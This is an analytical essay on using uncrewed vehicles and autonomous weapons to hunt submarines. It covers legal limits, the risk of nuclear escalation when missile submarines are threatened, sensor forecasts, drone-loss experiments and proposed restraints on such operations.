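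In October 2026, Admiral Gary Roughead, a former head of the US Navy, said he expected people to keep control of attacks except in immediate self-defence. Under water, the reason for this exception is that a torpedo could strike before an order arrives. A torpedo at 40 knots covers two nautical miles in three minutes, while sending a 1,000-byte report over a 100-kilometre acoustic link at 100 bits a second and getting a short order back takes nearly four minutes.

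However, self-defence could mean destroying the torpedo or attacking the submarine that fired it. Destroying the torpedo requires little judgment about who fired it, while attacking the submarine requires the same identification as any other attack. Since the defending vessel has no crew, a government may prefer losing it to attacking the submarine. An exception limited to stopping the incoming weapon would give up little and be much harder to abuse.

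A more permissive approach is to authorise attacks in advance throughout a declared area. The Pentagon's new targeting doctrine, as quoted by NDTV, says the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". In most submarine hunts, the difficulty of communicating is a better reason for autonomy than speed, which is a weak one. A government could announce a zone around a strait, keep its own submarines out and warn neutral states to keep theirs on the surface. Its weapons could then treat any submerged submarine there as hostile, even if the enemy jammed their communications.

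Under the San Remo Manual, a force that declares such a zone must still distinguish lawful targets from other vessels, so a neutral vessel that ignored the warning would not automatically become a lawful target. The zone also doesn't help the software tell a submarine from a whale or a wreck. In the Falklands War of 1982, Britain declared a zone 200 nautical miles in radius, and its crews still fired many weapons at contacts that weren't submarines. This counts against relying on a declared zone to prevent mistakes, but people had approved those attacks, so human approval didn't prevent the mistakes either.

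The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or directly target people, and restricts the rest, according to A News. The ban on targeting people would probably not cover an anti-submarine weapon, because it targets a vessel, even though the attack might kill a hundred sailors. Whether the ban on unpredictable effects applied would depend on how well the navy could predict what the weapon would attack.

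The restrictions might resemble the committee's detailed recommendations of 2021, which include limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, limiting the duration and area of use, and avoiding places where civilians are present. An order to attack submarines in a small closed area for 12 hours could meet all of these. The committee also wants people to be able to supervise the weapon, intervene in time and switch it off. A mine with a cable to shore could meet that condition, but a UUV that stays silent for 48 hours could not.

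## Could hunting submarines with machines cause escalation, including nuclear escalation?

In a war, an enemy submarine that carries nuclear missiles is as lawful a target as any other warship. But sinking it would destroy part of the enemy's nuclear arsenal. The enemy might respond with nuclear weapons, or use them sooner if it expected to lose its missile submarines. Uncrewed vehicles would endanger fewer of the attacker's people, but more vehicles would be hunting in the waters where these submarines patrol, and for longer.

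### Why missile submarines are different

An enemy can map airfields and missile silos in advance, but not the location of a missile submarine (SSBN) on patrol. An owner that expects its SSBNs to survive a surprise attack has less reason to fire first in a crisis. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, calls the hunt for these submarines strategic ASW. The more common kind, tactical ASW, protects ships and land targets from attack submarines.

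Attack submarines and ballistic missile submarines (SSBNs) are hard to separate at sea. American SSBNs patrol alone and can reach tens of millions of square kilometres of open ocean, while Russian and Chinese SSBNs mostly stay in bastions. Stefanick places the Russian bastions in the Barents and Kara seas and the Sea of Okhotsk, and the Chinese ones in the South China Sea and the Yellow Sea. Attack submarines guard these bastions, so a force that hunts attack submarines there will also meet SSBNs.

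Software will sometimes confuse attack submarines with ballistic missile submarines (SSBNs). If one submarine in four in a bastion is an SSBN, and the software labels nine in ten of each kind correctly, about one in 28 of the boats it labels as attack submarines will be an SSBN. After 20 sinkings based on that label, the chance of having sunk at least one SSBN is about 52%.

Even a perfect classifier would not reassure the other side. If Russian officers found a USV towing an array through the Barents Sea, they could not check whether it was programmed to ignore SSBNs, and its owner could change that programming with an update. In *Technology Doctrine and the Risk of Nuclear War*, Acton counts non-nuclear technologies that can threaten nuclear forces among the causes of a growing danger of escalation.

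### The argument over the Soviet bastions

Barry Posen, a political scientist at MIT, raised this problem when the US Navy was preparing to send attack submarines into the Soviet bastions. In *Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Posen (1982) warned that a large conventional war could push leaders towards decisions they neither intended nor wanted. NDU Press (2023) defines inadvertent escalation as the result of a deliberate act that the other side finds more threatening than intended, and accidental escalation as the result of an event nobody intended.

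NATO's policy at the time, Flexible Response, was meant to keep a war conventional for as long as possible. Posen thought that sinking SSBNs would defeat this purpose, because the Soviet Union could see the sinkings as the first phase of an attack on its nuclear forces. It might then use a nuclear weapon to warn the Americans off. In Filipoff's interview *Barry Posen on Risking Escalation and Scrutinizing Plans*, Posen says, "No nuclear-armed country likes losing its secure second-strike capability".

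Defenders of the strategy replied that the threat made war less likely, because Soviet leaders would know that attacking Western Europe would put their SSBNs at risk. They also argued that the threat kept Soviet attack submarines close to home protecting the SSBNs, away from Atlantic shipping. Some doubted that losing SSBNs one at a time would ever give Moscow a good reason to start a nuclear exchange it could not win.

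They could also point to experience. Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet whom Stefanick quotes, recalled that he knew where the Soviet SSBNs were and had an attack submarine following those at sea. So the Soviet Union tolerated close trailing of its deterrent in peacetime without a nuclear crisis. But nobody was sinking its submarines, so this is weak evidence of how its leaders would have reacted if somebody had.

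Posen accepted that the Soviet navy would keep its best submarines at home, but he thought the existence of American attack submarines was enough of a threat to keep them there without an attack. He would have relied on the barriers between the Kola Peninsula and the Atlantic and held the attack submarines in reserve. He also feared that the US Navy would press to send its attack submarines into the Barents Sea during a crisis, since SSBNs are easiest to trail as they leave port. Sending them there could have turned the crisis into an unnecessary war.

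The evidence doesn't settle the dispute. Posen knows of no thorough study of Soviet archives on whether the threat worked as a deterrent. His alternative of holding some attack submarines in reserve seems to offer most of the same benefit at less risk, provided the reserve is large enough for the opponent to take seriously. Such a reserve was easier to set aside in the 1980s. By Stefanick's figures, the United States had 96 attack submarines in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985 and 50 in 2022, so holding back ten would have taken about a tenth of the force in 1985 and a fifth in 2022.

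### The same idea in the Hudson plan

The 2020 Hudson Institute plan revives the defenders' argument, since it would send some attack submarines after opposing SSBNs to tie down the enemy's attack submarines. To tie down more than a few, the plan has to convince the enemy that its SSBNs are in real danger, and that belief might make the enemy consider using nuclear weapons, which is the risk Posen described. The plan therefore needs a threat serious enough to change how the enemy deploys its navy without changing its nuclear decisions, and nobody has shown how a commander would judge that.

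The benefit may also be smaller than it was in the Cold War. Stefanick expects China and Russia to look for cheaper ways to protect their SSBNs, such as mines, seabed sensors and uncrewed vehicles close to home. These would reduce the number of attack submarines needed to guard the SSBNs, leaving more available to threaten US shipping. The United States could therefore take on the nuclear risk and gain little protection for its shipping.

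In the later Hudson Institute report, *Fighting into the Bastions*, Clark and Walton propose that American attack submarines sink other submarines only when these pose an imminent threat to American SSBNs or to the United States. This exception is broader than it sounds, because an SSBN with missiles in range of American cities could always fit it. The report also lists tracking Russian SSBNs among the critical missions that improved defences could prevent.

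American policy on threatening SSBNs is unclear. Stefanick notes that high-level strategy documents called for it in the 1980s but no longer do. He also cites a 2018 statement by the American commander in the Pacific that an armed Chinese SSBN "must be countered", which could mean missile defence or ASW. Chinese planners would be imprudent to assume that it meant only missile defence.

Clingendael's *Pathways to Disaster* (2023) argued that Russia's spent missile stocks and NATO's expansion towards the Kola Peninsula made "use-it-or-lose-it" choices more likely for Moscow. In June 2025, however, Ukrainian drones destroyed or damaged Russian bombers that can carry nuclear weapons, and Russia did not respond with a nuclear strike. This suggests that nuclear-armed states may bear such losses better than Posen feared, but Russia's submarines and land-based missiles were untouched, so it never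 had to fear losing the means to retaliate.

### Could sensors make the oceans transparent?

The danger of hunting submarines with machines depends partly on whether the machines could find SSBNs. In *Transparent Oceans* (2020), a study from the Australian National University, Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues concluded that scientific advances would very likely make submarines detectable by the 2050s, and that progress in hiding them would only reduce this to likely.

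They base their case on the number of traces a submarine leaves. ANU Reporter's *Progress in detection tech could render submarines useless by the 2050s* lists physical, chemical and biological changes in the water, disturbance of the earth's magnetic field, and radiation from the reactor. A submarine with silenced machinery still leaves these traces. But the study is a structured forecast and does not describe a working sensor. Bradbury recommends the method for problems where the data are poor, uncertain or even speculative.

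The Strategist's *Prospects for game-changers in submarine-detection technology* notes that Western writers on deterrence went through fits of "transparent oceans anxiety" in the 1970s and 1980s, each time expecting a breakthrough that did not arrive. Those false alarms don't prove that the next prediction is wrong, and most of them predate cheap computing and large numbers of sensors.

Stefanick reaches nearly the opposite conclusion for the next 20 years. He accepts that sensors will improve but argues that the side protecting SSBNs will gain more from them. After detecting a submarine, the hunter has to keep tracking it through false alarms, decoys and jamming for the length of a crisis. Above a certain density of false alarms, tracking software can lose its targets altogether, however much computing power it has. He finds no available evidence that satellites can reliably search for and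 track an SSBN that stays deep and slow.

His argument about competing searches is especially relevant to machines. While a hunter looks for an SSBN, the defender is using sensors to look for the hunter. If, on average, the hunter would find the SSBN once a month and the defender would find the hunter three times a month, the chance that the hunter is found first is 3/(3 + 1), or 75%. The defender can raise that figure by adding sensors near its own coast, where they are easier to install and maintain. An SSBN crew that suspects it is being followed can also lead the follower past these sensors, which Cold War analysts called delousing.

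Uncrewed vehicles have this problem too. Stefanick thinks UUVs are unlikely to be able to trail SSBNs reliably and covertly within the next decade or two. They would have to match an SSBN's speed and stay at sea for long periods, and a group of them would have to exchange messages that could give them away.

The two forecasts conflict less than their conclusions suggest, since Stefanick's 20-year forecast ends at about the time the decade forecast by Bradbury and colleagues begins. They also use different standards. Even if somebody can usually detect a submarine, it does not follow that a government can destroy every SSBN at once. If hunters could track each of four SSBNs 80% of the time, and lost track of them independently, they would track all four at once only 41% of the time.

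Geography also makes a large difference. The USV in the earlier example can search 2,000 square nautical miles a day for a very quiet submarine. By Koopman's formula, it would take about 440 such vessels to have a 95% chance of passing within range of a given submarine in 30 days in 30 million square kilometres of ocean, but only about 20 in the Barents Sea. These figures are for a single detection and assume no false alarms, and the 20 vessels would have to survive within reach of Russian aircraft. Still, uncrewed search threatens Russian and Chinese SSBNs far more than American ones, and Russia and China can make the same calculation.

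Planners in both capitals also have to allow for being wrong. Washington might see a 59% chance that at least one SSBN is untracked as an excellent reason never to attack, while the country that owns the SSBNs might find the remaining 41% chance that all of them are tracked intolerable. That country could therefore come to fear the hunting systems well before they were effective.

### What machines add

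If uncrewed vehicles were already trailing submarines in peacetime, as the Hudson plan proposes, a navy would have less need to rush crewed submarines forward in a crisis, which was the step Posen feared most. But the opponent would be under constant surveillance and might remove the vehicles as soon as a crisis began, in which case the first shots of a war might be fired at machines.

An automated search could also threaten an SSBN without anyone having decided to threaten one. A planning system that sends more vehicles to its most promising contact might gather ten of them around one submarine overnight, while the commander who had approved the search was asleep. If that submarine was an SSBN, its crew would hear what sounded like preparation for an attack.

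Clark and Walton's proposals for the bastions raise the risk further. They want uncrewed vehicles to secretly map sensors, cables and mines in places like the Barents Sea before a war, then destroy sensors and communications when the fighting starts. This is meant to protect American attack submarines, but the same sensors protect Russia's SSBNs. A Russian admiral who lost them would have trouble telling whether the United States was trying to get its submarines through safely or starting a strike on Russia's nuclear deterrent.

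CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* summarises the more familiar worry that fast autonomous weapons could set off "flash wars" before people can intervene. In a wargame that RAND reported in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. RAND also expects machines to be worse than people at interpreting signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate.

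Submarine hunting is slow by comparison, so RAND's warning about signals applies to it better than the one about speed. A submarine that turns for home may be signalling restraint or evading, but tracking software would record the same change of course in both cases. A UUV out of contact also can't receive an order to back off, so it can prolong a confrontation.

### The glider that China seized

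The glider seizure of December 2016 ended quietly. The USNS Bowditch, an American survey ship with a civilian crew, was recovering two gliders about 50 nautical miles north-west of Subic Bay in the Philippines. The crew of a Chinese navy ship that had been following the Bowditch lowered a boat and took one of them. The Bowditch's crew radioed to ask for the glider back, but the Chinese ship sailed away. The United States protested through diplomatic channels and got the glider back five days after the seizure.

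China's seizure of the glider fits what Baker (2025) calls irregular activity, meaning harmful and sometimes covert acts between ordinary diplomacy and war. The dispute would have been far harder to settle quickly if the Chinese crew had seized American sailors. But the glider was unarmed, cost about $150,000 and collected data such as salinity and temperature. A UUV carrying recordings of Chinese SSBNs would be worth much more to both sides, and China would have a stronger reason to keep it.

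### Experiments on losing machines and losing people

Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, tested whether losing an uncrewed aircraft provokes less retaliation than losing a crewed one. He divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams and gave each 30 minutes to plan a response after a fictional country shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over an ally's territory. Four teams were told the aircraft was a Predator drone, and the other three were told it was a similar aircraft whose crew of four had all been killed. The scenarios were otherwise identical.

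All three teams that had lost a crew recommended military strikes. None of the four that had lost a drone did, preferring diplomatic protests, fighter escorts and shows of force. One officer said, "We are not going to war over a Predator." If the type of aircraft made no difference, there would be a 1 in 35 chance that the three teams choosing strikes were the three that had lost a crew, so the result is some evidence of a real difference despite the small number of games.

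Lin-Greenberg then surveyed 158 American officers with a similar scenario. They also chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the aircraft's pilot had been rescued. Real cases follow the pattern. Russia took no visible action when Turkey shot down one of its drones in October 2015, but it bombed Turkish-backed rebels after Turkey shot down a crewed jet the next month.

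A machine's low cost can also encourage its use. UNIDIR warns in *Armed UAV in conflict escalation and inter-State crisis* (2023) that armed drones may lower the political threshold for force by making it seem less risky. In 2016 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, measured both effects. Its *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force* reports what 259 members of the American public would approve of in a territorial dispute.

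| Action | If the aircraft is a drone | If it has a crew |
|---|---|---|
| Send an aircraft that has an even chance of being shot down | 52% | About 42% |
| Shoot down the other side's aircraft | 72% | 45% |
| After losing an aircraft, shoot down the next one the other side sends | 23% | 64% |

As a rough illustration, if the last two rows are taken as the chances that governments would act, a drone that enters disputed territory leads to a second shootdown 17% of the time, and a crewed aircraft 29% of the time. Each drone flight is safer, but a country that sent twice as many drones as it would have sent crewed aircraft would cause slightly more second shootdowns. The Hudson plan depends on sending many more vehicles than navies now send ships.

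CNAS found that 263 respondents in India were much more willing than Americans to escalate after losing a drone, and that the Indian respondents' answers did not differ significantly between drones and crewed aircraft. Among all respondents, people with military service were also more willing to escalate over a drone. Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more* (2019) asks whether Chinese or Russian officers would behave like the Americans in Lin-Greenberg's games, but nobody has published an answer for submarines.

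Sending an uncrewed system may also be a weaker threat than sending a crewed one. According to Military Times, some of Lin-Greenberg's players chose a crewed bomber over an uncrewed one because it showed "skin in the game", and many wanted to send both. RAND likewise found that crewed systems may deter better. Dunley (2024), in *Small Mobile Pieces of National Sovereignty*, points out that the status of uncrewed vessels is still unsettled among both operators and adversaries, which affects signalling and escalation. Two governments might therefore disagree about whether a USV sent to warn a submarine away shows serious commitment or is merely disposable.

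Lin-Greenberg expects restraint to weaken if an opponent keeps destroying drones, and one of his players would have considered a special forces raid or a strike to keep an "extremely sensitive" aircraft out of enemy hands. MIT SHASS's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* quotes his later view that drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder", which give leaders more points at which to stop but also more small steps by which to escalate.

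The larger problem is that these experiments study the side that loses the machine. If an uncrewed vehicle sinks an SSBN, the other side loses a hundred or more sailors and part of its nuclear deterrent. Removing the crew from the hunting vehicle does not reduce that loss. The experiments support using uncrewed vehicles to watch and follow submarines, but not to attack them.

### Proposed restraints

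One proposal is to keep hunters out of the waters where SSBNs patrol. David Logan, whom Stefanick quotes, suggests limiting ASW against Chinese SSBNs and accepts that this might mean giving up some conventional advantage. Yeldham, in *Ocean Transparency and Australia's Impact on Nuclear Stability*, similarly wants Australia to leave its adversaries' submarines some secrecy, so that Russia and China have less incentive to strike first.

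One objection to keeping hunters out of the bastions is that attack submarines would shelter there too and come out when it suited them. China's neighbours would also not accept the South China Sea as a Chinese sanctuary. A narrower version of the proposal would put the hunters at the exits, as Posen wanted. Sensors in the gap between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, for instance, can detect attack submarines on their way to the Atlantic without entering the Barents Sea. This works less well where missile range or geography lets attack submarines attack targets from inside the bastion.

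Rules for trailing could allow vehicles to follow attack submarines but require them to break off from an SSBN, or could limit how many may gather around one boat. Under the first rule, a vehicle would still have to follow a contact for some time to learn what it is, and by then it would have collected the data the rule was meant to protect. An opponent could also make an attack submarine sound like an SSBN to shake off its followers. A limit on numbers is more practical because software can apply it before anyone has identified the submarine. It would at least prevent ten vehicles from converging overnight, though the other side would have to take the limit on trust.

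Notification means telling the opponent in advance where vehicles will operate or what certain signals mean. Its main weakness is that the message may not reach the submarine's crew. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American warships dropped small practice charges to make the Soviet submarine B-59 surface. Washington had sent Moscow an explanation of the signal, but the crew apparently never received it. The Americans didn't know that B-59 carried a nuclear torpedo, and by some accounts its captain came close to using it. Small weapons that a UAV drops to frighten a submarine away could cause the same misunderstanding. Giving notice also reveals where the sensors are, so navies will resist doing it except for the vehicles they least need to hide.

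A fourth restraint would require a head of government or defence minister to approve any attack on a possible SSBN. This fits Posen's broader advice that civilian leaders read the operational plans themselves instead of leaving them to the navy. The objection is that nearly every contact in a bastion is a possible SSBN. In the earlier example, even a boat labelled as an attack submarine has a 3.6% chance of being an SSBN. If ministers had to approve every attack where that chance was above 1%, every attack would need their approval, and many submarines would escape while they were deciding.

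Delay may be acceptable in those few waters, but the rule would also have to cover weapons that cannot request approval. A Hammerhead mine off the Kola Peninsula would fire at SSBNs as well as attack submarines, and a UUV out of contact could not receive a minister's answer. To follow the rule, a government would have to keep both away from ports and straits that SSBNs use, including some of the Hudson plan's highest-priority locations for them.
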